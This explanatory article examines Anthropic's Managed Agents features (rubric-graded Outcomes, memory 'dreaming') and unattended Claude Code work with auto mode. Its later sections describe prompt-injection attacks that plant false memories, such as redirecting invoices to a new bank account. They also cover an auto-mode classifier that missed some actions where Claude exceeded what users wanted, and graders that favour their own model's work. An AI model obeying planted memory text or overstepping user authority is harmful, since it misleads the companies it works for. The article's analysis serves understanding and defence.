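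An ordinary interruption doesn't end a workflow either, though it can pause one. Anthropic's *Reference* for Managed Agents says the command to stop an agent "ends no workflow run".

Subagents and workflows were both still in beta at the end of November. On 12 November, Anthropic introduced a self-hosted form of Managed Agents for customers who want to keep the agents, credentials and session history on their own systems, and a public preview on Amazon's Bedrock service followed on 2 December, according to Anthropic's *Articles*. Developers who had built agents with the May version could keep their old configuration. The new one turns workflows on unless the developer turns them off, and it also lets the lead agent create subagents that the developer never listed.

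## Outcomes, which grade an agent's work against a written standard

A person usually checks the work of an agent or a team of agents by reading the draft, noting what is wrong and prompting again. Lesse and Jiang presented a partial remedy, Outcomes, in the keynote, and Dario Amodei described checking as a bottleneck on stage that afternoon. With Outcomes, the developer writes the standard in advance, and a separate instance of the model, the grader, checks the agent's work against it.

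This sounded to Willison like a "Ralph loop", in which a script keeps sending an agent back to the same job. Outcomes adds a separate grader that decides when the job is finished and, until then, gives the agent a list of faults to fix.

### How the loop works

The developer first sends the session a description of the work and a rubric, a written list of criteria that the finished work must meet. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* gives the example of a spreadsheet that estimates the value of the retailer Costco. The description is one line, followed by a much longer rubric that requires, among other things, five years of past revenue, a projection at least five years ahead and a long-term growth rate no higher than the economy's.

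The agent starts as soon as the message arrives and saves its files in an output folder. The harness then starts a grader with its own context window, which contains the rubric and the work but none of the agent's reasoning. The grader runs on the same model as the agent and has the same tools, according to *Outcomes*, a tutorial on Anthropic's developer site (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026). If the agent can search the web, so can the grader.

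The grader judges each criterion separately and explains which ones failed. The agent uses this explanation to revise its work. A new grader then rechecks everything, including the parts that passed, because fixing one part can break another. The loop continues until the work passes or the attempts run out. The default is three attempts, and the developer can allow up to 20.

Each round of grading ends with one of five results:

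| Result | Reason | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The work meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
| Needs revision | The work falls short on at least one criterion | The agent makes another attempt |
| Maximum iterations reached | The attempts have run out | The agent sends a final reply and the session goes idle, with no further grading |
| Failed | The rubric does not fit the work, for example because it contradicts the description | The session goes idle |
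| Interrupted | The developer has stopped the work | The developer can start a new outcome |

Only one outcome can be active at a time, but the developer can set another afterwards or continue the session as an ordinary conversation. Anthropic charges no separate fee for grading, as Sangle explains in *Claude Managed Agents Outcomes*. Each extra round still costs money, because both the agent and the grader use tokens and the session keeps running. Raising the limit on attempts doesn't help if the grader gives the same feedback every time. In that case, the agent probably can't act on it, and the developer needs to change the rubric.

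### How the developer learns that a job is done

Webhooks, also new on 6 May, notify a developer's software when something important happens in a session. Without them, the software has to follow events as they happen or repeatedly check the session's status, and both are awkward for a job that takes hours. The developer registers a web address, and Anthropic sends a short message there with the type of event and an identification number. The message doesn't include the work itself, so the software uses the number to fetch the session's current state. Anthropic signs each message so that the software can reject forgeries.

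Software that needs to know whether the work passed should fetch the session and read the result, not rely on webhook messages alone. Otherwise it might deliver a file that was still failing when the attempts ran out. Anthropic's *Subscribe to webhooks* explains that the message about grading goes out after every round, so the first one may only mean that the first draft failed. Another message goes out when the session becomes idle, but that also happens when the session is waiting for a person to approve an action. The messages can also arrive out of order.

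Messages can also get lost, because Anthropic tries to deliver each one up to three times and then drops it without telling the developer. A company that needs to know about every finished job has to check its sessions too from time to time.

### The fast-charging brief

Nowicki and Bhat demonstrate the loop with a one-page brief on the economics of public fast charging for electric cars in the United States. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to cover seven topics, including construction costs, demand charges (fees based on a customer's peak power use) and the finances of a named charging company. It could cite at most six sources and had to copy a short quotation from each.

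The task description only listed the topics, while the rubric set out what counted as covering them. For demand charges, the brief had to give a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. For the charging company, it had to give the net profit or loss from the company's most recent annual or quarterly report and cite the filing on the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) website. The grader also had to open every cited page, find the quotation and check that it supported the claim.

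The first draft met the standard on five of the seven topics. It described demand charges as a major uncertainty without giving a figure, and it cited a news site for the charging company EVgo's losses. The agent added a demand charge of $20 per kilowatt and found a figure for EVgo on the SEC's website.

The second draft passed on six of the seven topics. The new EVgo document came from the SEC's website, but it was an earnings press release filed as an exhibit. The grader rejected it because the rubric required an annual or quarterly report and explicitly ruled out press releases. If the rubric had required only a document from the SEC's website, the loop could have ended there. On the third attempt, the agent cited a page from EVgo's annual report, and the grader passed all seven topics. The job took 12 minutes and 56 seconds, which cost less than two cents at Anthropic's hourly rate for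 running time, excluding tokens.

The finished brief still broke the rubric. The agent wrote it on 6 May 2026 but cited the annual report for 2024, even though the 2025 report, EVgo's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), had been public since 9 March. EVgo (2026) had announced a net loss of $95.4 million for 2025, down from $126.7 million the year before, so the net loss in the brief was about a third higher than the latest figure. The first draft had used an even older figure, from the first quarter of 2024, but the grader had objected only to the news site.

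Another fault was that the last citation, for a claim about EVgo's loss, quoted only the heading of a financial table, which gave the dates but not the loss. The grader still reported that all six quotations supported their claims. The tutorial presents the run as a success and mentions neither mistake.

The example is good evidence that a precise rubric can catch an error a quick reader would miss, and that "satisfied" doesn't mean correct. The rubric required the most recent report, but not proof that it was the most recent. The developer could have told the grader to give the report's filing date and confirm that the company had not filed a later one.

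### The gains that Anthropic reported

Anthropic said in its launch post that Outcomes raised agents' task success rate by as much as 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on hard problems. On internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word files and 10.1% for PowerPoint files.

Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks, the success rates without Outcomes, the models it used or the extra cost. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the 10.1% increase on PowerPoint tasks could be relative or in percentage points. If agents had succeeded on half of those tasks before, the new success rate would be about 55% in the first case and 60.1% in the second. "Up to 10 points" describes the best result, so it doesn't show what a typical customer should expect.

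It would help to know whether the standard prompting loop included the grading criteria. If it didn't, some of the gain may have come from writing them down. This is plausible because an Anthropic engineer saw that effect while building a similar loop for web design. According to a company post in March, putting the criteria in the prompt made even the first drafts noticeably better, before the agent had received any feedback. A fairer test would give both agents the same rubric and number of tokens.

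The launch post also cites a customer, Wisedocs, which processes medical claims documents. Anthropic says that reviews there "now run 50% faster". Wisedocs' *Agentic Document Verification with Claude Managed Agents* explains that this figure is for human auditors working with the agent. The agent checks a sample of processed documents against the company's procedures and writes a report, which the auditors verify. With this help, they worked 50% faster than alone and caught 30% more mistakes.

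The auditors alone were about 30% faster than the agent alone and caught 20% more mistakes. Wisedocs also considered using managed agents for its main document processing but decided against it because its existing system was seven times faster at roughly a tenth of the cost.

It is hard to tell how much Outcomes contributed to the 50%. The agent also had detailed written guidelines and a memory of common problems, and its work typically passed the rubric within one iteration. The agent may have been good enough to leave the grader little to correct, or the rubric, which covered the company's procedures and some formatting, may have been easy to satisfy. Wisedocs didn't say how many files it tested.

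### Loose rubrics

Nowicki and Bhat warn mainly against a rubric that is too easy. By default, they write, a grader tends to approve everything. If the rubric requires only that the brief cover demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the brief without opening a source. Most first drafts get through this way, and the agent never has to revise. An overly strict grader is the less serious mistake, because an extra round does less harm than accepting a bad draft.

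They recommend making the grader give evidence for each verdict, such as a page it fetched or a formula it traced. The rubric should also rule out likely shortcuts and list what the grader should ignore, or the agent may use up its attempts on style. A developer who has no rubric can give Claude a good example of the finished work, ask what makes it good and turn the answer into criteria.

Anthropic's own Costco rubric shows how hard it is to write a good rubric. It requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable". A grader can easily check whether the assumptions are stated, but the rubric doesn't define "reasonable". It also doesn't require the grader to compare the revenue figures with Costco's accounts, so a tidy spreadsheet with wrong numbers might pass.

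### A model grading its own work

Even with a strict rubric, the agent and the grader run on the same model. Anthropic addresses this by keeping the agent's conversation from the grader, and research supports this approach. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by Anthropic researchers, tested how models judge the same work in different settings. In a coding test, a model rating code in a new context scored working code higher than broken code about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model had written the code in its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. The effect came mostly from where the code appeared in the conversation, and telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

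However, a new context does not make the model a thorough reviewer. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. In a new session, the model found only 27% of them on average. Reviewing in a new session worked better overall than reviewing twice in the original session, but not clearly better than reviewing once there. The study was small, and its sole author had to discard a run because of doubtful records. The model also had only general instructions, not a rubric for each piece, so an Outcomes grader might find more errors.

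The grader may also favor its own model's work, even if it hasn't seen how the agent produced it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rubrics whose criteria a program could check, so they knew the right answers. They looked only at criteria the work had failed and counted how often each model wrongly passed them. This avoids counting a strong model's deserved high marks for its own work as bias, a problem described in *Beyond the Surface* (2025).

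On coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when grading its own work as when grading an unrelated model's. For GPT-5, the ratio was about 20. But the bias depended on the task, and Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear sign of it on an instruction-following test. *Beyond the Surface* is also somewhat reassuring, because it found less self-preference in larger models than in smaller ones.

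These judges answered a single prompt, while an Outcomes grader can use the agent's tools to gather evidence. If the agent can run code, the grader can run a test and see whether it passes, which leaves little room for favoritism. Evidence helps less with criteria such as whether a text matches a company's style, which Every planned to check with Outcomes in Spiral.

A good grader takes a lot of work to build, according to Anthropic's March post. "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent," the engineer wrote, referring to quality assurance. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer searched its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions. After several rounds the grading was reasonable, though it still missed some bugs. Developers who use Outcomes can revise their rubrics in the same way,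 but Anthropic shows them only the grader's explanation, not its reasoning, so they may never learn that it found a fault and dismissed it. They can still check a sample of passed work by hand.

A different model might catch some of what Claude misses. Song (2026) tested this in a follow-up experiment with the same planted errors, reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?* One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Managed agents run only on Claude, so a developer who wants a second opinion from another company's model has to arrange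 it outside the grading loop.

This checking is worth paying for only when the agent is likely to get something wrong. In one of the engineer's tests, building a program for making video games cost more than 20 times as much with a planner and an evaluator as with a single agent. Only the more expensive system produced a working game. With the newer Opus 4.6, the agent could reliably do more of the work by itself, and the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on those parts. It still helped with the parts near the limit of what the model could do.

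## Dreaming, which revises an agent's memory between sessions

By default, agents carry nothing over from one session to the next. The agent that wrote the fast-charging brief learned from its grader that a press release could not replace an annual report, but it would start its next session without that lesson. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic released memory stores for Managed Agents in public beta, which let agents write down what they need for later sessions. Dreaming, which Anthropic launched at the conference, revises what agents have written in these stores.

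### Memory stores

A memory store is a set of text files that appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox. The agent reads and edits the files with its ordinary tools, and the platform adds a short description of the store to the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a session can have up to eight stores, and the developer decides which ones the agent can edit. A company could keep its house rules in a read-only store shared by all its agents, and each customer's preferences in a separate store.

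Customers reported large gains from memory alone. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors and 27% lower costs. Mahes, an Anthropic product manager, put the drop in errors at 90% in the conference talk *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*. Neither account explains what Rakuten counted as an error.

The notes tend to get messier over time, because agents write them in the middle of other work and each agent draws only on its own session. An agent may add a note without checking whether it contradicts an older one. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for the new feature, lists the resulting problems as duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. Mahes added that agents were also missing lessons other agents had already learned.

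### How a dream works

A dream is a background job that a developer can start by hand, on a schedule or whenever an agent finishes a task. It takes one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The platform copies the store. Claude then compares the notes with the transcripts and produces a reorganized version, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding lessons from across the sessions. The original store is unchanged.

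Suppose an agent prepares a shop's weekly sales report, and a developer runs a dream after three sessions:

| Subject | Notes before the dream | What the transcripts contain | Note after the dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date format | Session 1: "Write dates day first." Session 2: "Write dates year first." Session 3: "Use year-first dates." | The manager asked for the new format in session 2 | "Write dates year first, as in 2026-05-18." |
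| Recipient | Session 1: "Send the report to Ana." | In session 3, the manager mentioned that Ben had taken over from Ana | "Send the report to Ben." |
| Sales export | None | The export failed at 9:00 in all three sessions and worked at 9:15 | "The export has failed at 9:00 three times. Start at 9:15." |

No single session contained enough evidence for the last note. The first note could be a mistake, though. According to Anthropic's documentation, a dream replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. If the manager wanted year-first dates only for the report in session 2, the dream would have wrongly recorded that exception as a general rule.

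Mahes demonstrated dreaming on a week of sessions in which agents had responded to alerts about failing software. Claude merged five duplicate notes into one and removed a stale one. It also found that several agents had started work exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor use elsewhere and left a note suggesting that inefficient retries might be making the fault worse. In the keynote's moon-landing demonstration, dreaming produced a playbook file for later landings.

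Mahes said that, besides giving a wider view, doing this outside the agents' own sessions lets the agents concentrate on their tasks, and nobody has to wait while Claude tidies the notes.

When the dream is done, the developer can attach the new store to future sessions or delete it. Anthropic also offers automatic updates without a review. Developers can attach a store only when they create a session, so sessions already in progress keep the old notes. Because the dream works from a copy, the new store may be missing anything agents add to the old one while the dream is running.

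Developers can steer a dream with written instructions, for example to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. Instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so developers have to make those edits directly in the finished store.

In June, Anthropic put the usual running time of a dream at minutes to tens of minutes, but by November its documentation gave a range of minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges the chosen model's normal token price for dreams, so the cost grows roughly in line with the number and length of the sessions. If Claude reads 100 sessions of 50,000 tokens once each, the five million input tokens cost $25 on Opus 4.7, and output is extra. Anthropic advises developers to start with a small batch.

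A dream can fail if it runs out of time, the store is too large, or someone deletes one of the sessions while the dream is running. A failed or canceled dream leaves a partly finished store, so software that switches to new stores automatically needs to check that the dream was completed.

### What "self-improving" means

Anthropic's launch post promises "self-improving agents". Dreaming improves an agent by revising the stored text it draws on, without retraining the model. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) points out that the memory system doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to a given text. If the developer removed the memory store, the agent would lose these improvements.

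Some commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, therefore objected to the name, according to the independent notes in *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*. One described the process as writing notes into a file and putting them back into the context later. That is a fair description. Using a file also makes the method easy to control, because a developer can read, correct or delete a note, which nobody can do with a lesson stored in the weights. But the notes have no effect unless the agent opens the file and follows them.

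### Harvey's sixfold gain

In May, Anthropic's main evidence for dreaming came from Harvey, the legal software company. According to the launch post, completion rates in Harvey's tests rose about sixfold because agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools. Mahes said the increase was on one of Harvey's legal benchmarks.

Neither gave the completion rate before or after. A rise from 1% to 6% and one from 15% to 90% are both sixfold, but only the second would let a law firm hand over much work to the agents. Anthropic also left out the number of tasks, the model and the cost. It did not say whether Harvey tested the agents on the same tasks they had dreamed about. If so, the gain would be much less impressive.

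The grading method can also affect the size of a gain. On the day of the conference, Harvey published a legal benchmark with 1,250 tasks, described in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). An agent completes a task only if its work passes every criterion, and one example, a memo about a company takeover, has 57 of them. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others, it would complete 0.95^57, or about 5%, of such tasks. At 98%, it would complete about 32%, roughly six times as many. Neither company has confirmed that Harvey used this benchmark or one graded like it, but if it did, a modest improvement in the work could have produced the sixfold gain.

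It is also unclear what Harvey compared dreaming with. If the other agents had no memory, ordinary notes might account for much of the difference. *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 on a test of database questions with memory and 0.655 without it, but those scores are for memory, not dreaming. A developer could also read a few failed transcripts and add a workaround for a troublesome file type to the system prompt by hand.

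### Later experiments

Anthropic published more evidence in *The components of agent memory* on 6 November 2026. The experiments tested dreaming as a general technique, so the results may not apply to the exact process customers use.

One of them used the video game Pokémon Red, in which the player must cross a mountain from west to east. Claude had noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so each time it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes how Claude fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a dream on the same notes, in which Claude checked them against the transcript and corrected the mistake. The next run reached the city after 1,935 actions. A run without any memory never got past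 the mountain either.

This example shows why a dream needs the transcripts, since the notes alone would not have revealed the mistake. But Anthropic chose a case with a known error and seems to have made only one run of each kind, so the experiment does not measure how often dreams find such errors or introduce new ones.

A larger test used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought in May. Over 128 sessions of dreaming, Claude turned them into a wiki of 222 linked pages. Anthropic graded agents' answers to 25 questions. With the wiki alone, agents met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions and 48% after 128. Agents with an ordinary search tool and no wiki met 53%, and agents with both met 61%. Adding the wiki to search also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. However, 25 questions are too few to be sure of the eight-point gain over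 search alone.

Clear instructions made a bigger difference in another experiment. Agents working in parallel on a set of contracts wrote their findings to one shared file and overwrote each other's work, so only 41 of 57 facts survived. A dream with a specific goal then rewrote the instructions to require a separate page for each contract and exact quotations of its terms, after which the agents kept all 57 facts.

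### Research on similar systems

Independent researchers have tested systems that resemble dreaming, with mixed results. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) trained a model to rewrite an agent's notes, rewarding it when the new notes helped the agent with later tasks. The researchers also removed notes at random to find out which ones mattered, since performance drops without a useful note, stays the same without a duplicate and improves without a harmful one. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the agent succeeded 41.1% of the time, seven percentage points more than with the strongest competing method, which kept 12 times as much in memory.

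Developers who use Anthropic's dreaming can apply part of this idea by running their automated evals with the old store and again with the new one, and switching only if the results improve.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports less encouraging results. When agents repeatedly condensed their experience into notes, their performance improved briefly or leveled off and then declined, in some cases to below what they achieved with no memory. Rewriting had damaged the notes, for instance when an update about one task overwrote what the agent had stored about another. The researchers could rule out bad experience as the cause because they had supplied correct solutions every time. On a simulated shopping task, agents that kept the raw records did not decline in this way.

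Anthropic's design protects against some of this because each dream rereads original transcripts, but it can read at most 100 of them. Once an agent has completed thousands of sessions, the older lessons may remain only in the store, and a developer who runs a dream every night rewrites that store about 30 times a month. Anthropic says how often to dream is still an open question and suggests basing it on how often agents use the memory.

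Leaving notes alone can be worse than rewriting them, at least in a small experiment reported in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026). An agent with rewritten notes answered 71% of questions that drew on several sessions, and one without any rewriting answered none. The experiment also included deliberately corrupting details during the rewriting, to test a theory that distorted dreams help the brain generalize. This did not help, and at the highest rate of corruption the score fell to 45%.

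An average can hide this kind of damage, because new successes can offset failures on tasks that the agent used to get right. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) therefore counts gains and losses separately, and reduces the losses by linking each stored lesson to the evidence for it. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes another memory system with a step called dreaming, also links merged notes to the records behind them. Such links would make a reviewer's job much easier. Anthropic does not promise them in its documentation, although in Mahes's demonstration Claude added a note that it had checked one entry against a transcript.

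### Wrong lessons and planted ones

An agent's mistake in one session spoils one piece of work, but if a dream turns that mistake into a rule, every agent that uses the store may repeat it. Anthropic urges particular caution with notes that load automatically at the start of each session, because agents get them even if they don't look for them.

An attacker can also plant a false memory by hiding an instruction in a web page. The instruction might tell any agent that reads it to record that the company's invoices now go to a new bank account. That agent may never handle an invoice, but another agent could find the note weeks later, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. The June version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that later sessions would read such text as trusted memory.

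*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of delayed attack on AI assistants, using documents, web pages and code repositories to plant false memories about the user. The assistants stored these memories in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi K2.6. Those figures measure only storage. For the attack to work, a later conversation must also retrieve the memory and act on it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, the attacker controls only what one outside tool returns, but the planted text can still affect later sessions.

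Defending against this is difficult. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving notes freely helps agents do better on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. Existing defenses against planted instructions only partly cover memory.

Anthropic's main safeguard is read-only access. Agents can edit stores by default, and the company advises developers to lock any that agents don't need to edit. The platform also records which session made each change, so a developer who finds a planted note can trace it, restore the earlier text and remove the bad version from the history. But old versions may disappear after 30 days, and a planted note can go unused for longer. Developers who want a longer history have to export it.

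Dreaming could bypass the read-only setting. An agent that can't write to a store still leaves a transcript, which includes any web page it has read. If the developer later runs a dream over that session, Claude could copy an attacker's text from that page into the new store. jc-aiwiki's *memory and dreaming self learning agents talk* lists contaminated memory as a question the conference talk left open, along with how to keep one customer's transcripts out of another's notes. The developer chooses the sessions for each dream, so the simplest precaution is to leave out those that handled untrusted material and never combine different customers' sessions.

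For everything else, the protection is that a person reviews the new store before it goes into use. This is practical for a few dozen notes, but by November a store could hold 10,000, up from 2,000 in June, and few teams would read them all after every dream. They could at least compare the old and new stores and read what changed, starting with notes about payments, passwords or permissions.

### Still a research preview

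Dreaming was still not open to all developers in mid-November, when the documentation called it a research preview, although Anthropic's May recap of the conference had suggested otherwise. Developers who apply through Anthropic's access form, *Claude Managed Agents*, join a waitlist. The form warns that Anthropic may make changes that break their software, with as little as a week's notice.

At first, developers could run dreams only on Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, but by November they could choose from ten models, including Fable 5.2. Customers who need Anthropic to retain no data can use dreaming only with the self-hosted form of Managed Agents.

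## Claude Code and the move to unattended programming

Outcomes and dreaming help managed agents work for longer without a person, and in the last part of the keynote Anthropic presented Claude Code as able to do the same. A year earlier, Cat Wu had read every edit Claude tried to make and every permission request. Now, Wu said, "most of us" let Claude act without asking and check in once it has tested its changes and prepared a pull request (a proposed change that someone reviews before merging). The quote comes from Sozai's transcript of the London keynote, which repeated much of the San Francisco one.

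### Starting a job and looking after it

Routines start jobs when nobody is at the keyboard. A routine is a saved prompt with one or more code repositories and connections to outside services such as Slack. A schedule, a GitHub event or a call from another program can start it. It runs on Anthropic's servers, so the developer can close the laptop. Anthropic noted at the launch in April that developers previously had to manage their own schedulers and servers to do this.

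In an example from Anthropic's documentation, when software starts producing errors, a monitoring tool calls the routine and passes on the alert. Claude finds where the program failed, compares the failure with recent code changes, and opens a draft pull request with a possible fix for the on-call engineer to review.

Nobody is there to clear up a misunderstanding during a run, so the prompt has to state the job and what counts as success. Developers also have to check more than the run's status, because "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without an error. Claude may still have failed to reach a service or finish the work. A routine can use all of its owner's connected services unless the owner removes some, and everything it does on GitHub or Slack appears under the owner's name.

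Once a pull request is open, automated checks usually build the software and run its tests. The automatic fixing feature monitors the pull request and updates the code if a check fails, a reviewer asks for a change or newer code conflicts with it. Willison had not come across this feature before the keynote and could find only a release notes entry on it.

Code Review sends a team of agents through a code change and related files to look for bugs that the tests may miss. Wu said that thousands of companies used it every day. Claude Security scans the whole code base overnight, ranks weaknesses by severity and lets the user start a Claude Code session to repair each one. Separate security reviews check individual changes for common faults such as exposed passwords, according to *Code with Claude, relived*.

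The redesigned desktop app helps programmers who are running many jobs see which ones are stuck. It lists sessions on the user's computer and on Anthropic's servers, and marks those that are running, blocked or waiting for an answer. It can also preview the program Claude is working on. InfoQ reported that Dickson Tsai of the Claude Code team demonstrated split views, comments on individual changes, and a tool that lets Claude set up a separate branch for its work.

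Remote control lets a user start a session on a computer and continue it from a phone. Willison preferred to use the web version of Claude Code on a phone because it didn't require leaving a laptop open.

### How auto mode decides

None of this saves much time if Claude stops to ask before every command. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could avoid the interruptions by confining Claude to a sandbox, which took work to set up, or by turning off the checks, which was unsafe in most situations.

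Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the developer can review and undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and tasks for subagents, go to a classifier, a model that judges whether each one may go ahead. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons about it more carefully in a second pass.

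The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker could have planted instructions in them. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude prepares to delete branches from the shared repository. The classifier blocks this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude has to stop and ask a person.

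In the first published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 such actions overnight would run into about four needless blocks. The classifier also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

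By August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding job. The testers stopped the command about 14% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful as a session went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

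The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a company's database. Still, Anthropic found that users in general approved 97% of requests, which suggests that many approve them out of habit.

The other evidence is more mixed. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was more than twice as common with manual approval as with auto mode, but the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work. An outside company tried 720 attacks using planted instructions, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But auto mode's checks added little, because the latest models resisted all but about 0.1% of the attacks without them.

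Nobody is there to approve actions when a routine runs at night, so the developer has to ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than compare it with the risk of a distracted person clicking "approve". Limiting the repositories, services and websites that the routine can reach reduces the damage from any mistake the classifier misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

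### A refund at Acme Pay

Cherny's refund demonstration put most of these features together at a fictional payments company, Acme Pay. Cherny repeated it in London, where Sozai's transcript has the steps:

1. A routine watching the company's repository picked up a GitHub issue overnight and started a Claude Code session.
2. Claude wrote the refund feature. It handled several currencies, kept a record for the compliance team and guarded against duplicate messages, which might otherwise have caused a second refund.
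3. Claude opened the dashboard in a browser and tried a refund. The refund window closed before the success message appeared.
4. Claude traced the fault to a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It fixed the code and tried again in the browser.
5. Claude opened a pull request, and automatic fixing began to watch for failed checks, review comments and conflicts.
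6. One check failed because of a network timeout. Claude identified this as a known problem with the infrastructure and reran the check, which passed. The pull request was ready to merge.

Nobody had to type a prompt for this job because someone had already written the routine. Cherny said, "The default is now I'm going to have Claude prompt Claude Code" (the transcript garbles the product's name).

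People still had to decide that the dashboard needed refunds, whether to merge the result, and what a correct refund was. Suppose a customer paid €100 when that was worth $110, and the merchant refunds the purchase after its value has fallen to $105. Claude could write and test a feature that returns €100 or one that returns $110, and either could pass its tests, so someone at the company has to choose between them.

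The retry in the last step could also hide a real fault. A race condition often makes a test fail intermittently, so a second run may pass while the bug remains. In this case, Claude had a reason to blame the network. Cherny said that for Claude Code's own code base, the team tells Claude to fix the underlying cause instead of just rerunning the test.

A company that wants a person to approve every merge has to enforce that on GitHub. Routines normally put their changes on a separate branch, but the prompt can direct them to another one. GitHub's protection rules can prevent this, unless the account Claude uses has permission to bypass them.

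### How Bun's bot handles a bug report

Cherny's demonstration showed one successful run at a fictional company. That afternoon, Cherny and Jarred Sumner presented a real project in Anthropic's *Live coding session with Boris Cherny and Jarred Sumner* (2026). Sumner's programming tool, Bun, has a bot called robobun that runs on Claude Code. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on Bun.

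When someone files a bug report, robobun tries to reproduce the fault before any person looks at the report. It then writes a fix and a test. The bot can open a pull request only if the test fails on the previous version of Bun and passes on the fixed one. Together, these results show that the test detects a fault in the old version and that the change removes it.

This rule doesn't guarantee a good fix. Suppose a user reports that a date function fails on 29 February 2028, and the bot writes a test for that date. Correcting the leap-year calculation would make the test pass, but so would a special case for 2028 that left 2032 broken. Bun's other tests or a reviewer might catch the bad fix.

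Two automated reviewers examine robobun's work before a person does. CodeRabbit is mostly useful for checking style and the project's written rules. Anthropic's Code Review is better at finding unusual cases that depend on code outside the change, and it is wrong only about 10% of the time, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the session. Neither speaker seems to have explained how they measured this. Robobun answers the reviewers' comments and revises its code, and one pull request collected about 30 comments this way. *Anthropic ↔ SpaceX, Dreaming Lands & robobun Outpaces Jarred* (2026) records that Willison, who was in the audience, asked on X whether Sumner actually read all those comments.

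Over the previous three months, the bot had contributed more changes to Bun than Sumner had, even though people rejected some of its pull requests. It was already the project's most prolific contributor in December, when Bun announced its sale to Anthropic.

Sumner now mostly had to decide whether a fix was the right one and worth merging. Rejecting a fix was easier than rejecting a colleague's work, since it wouldn't hurt anyone's feelings. Robobun doesn't automatically build features people request in bug reports, because Sumner wasn't sure Claude's taste was good enough to decide what belonged in Bun.

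The setup also depends on a file of standing instructions for Claude on how to build Bun, run its tests and avoid past mistakes. When Claude repeats a mistake, the team adds a rule. A team can safely keep some of these instructions despite Anthropic's advice to keep harnesses simple, because even a much better model needs the command that builds Bun.

Sumner ran hundreds of agents every night, and the notes don't include their cost. Bun is also an easier case than most because it is a command-line tool, so an agent can often reproduce a bug without opening a browser or judging how a page looks.

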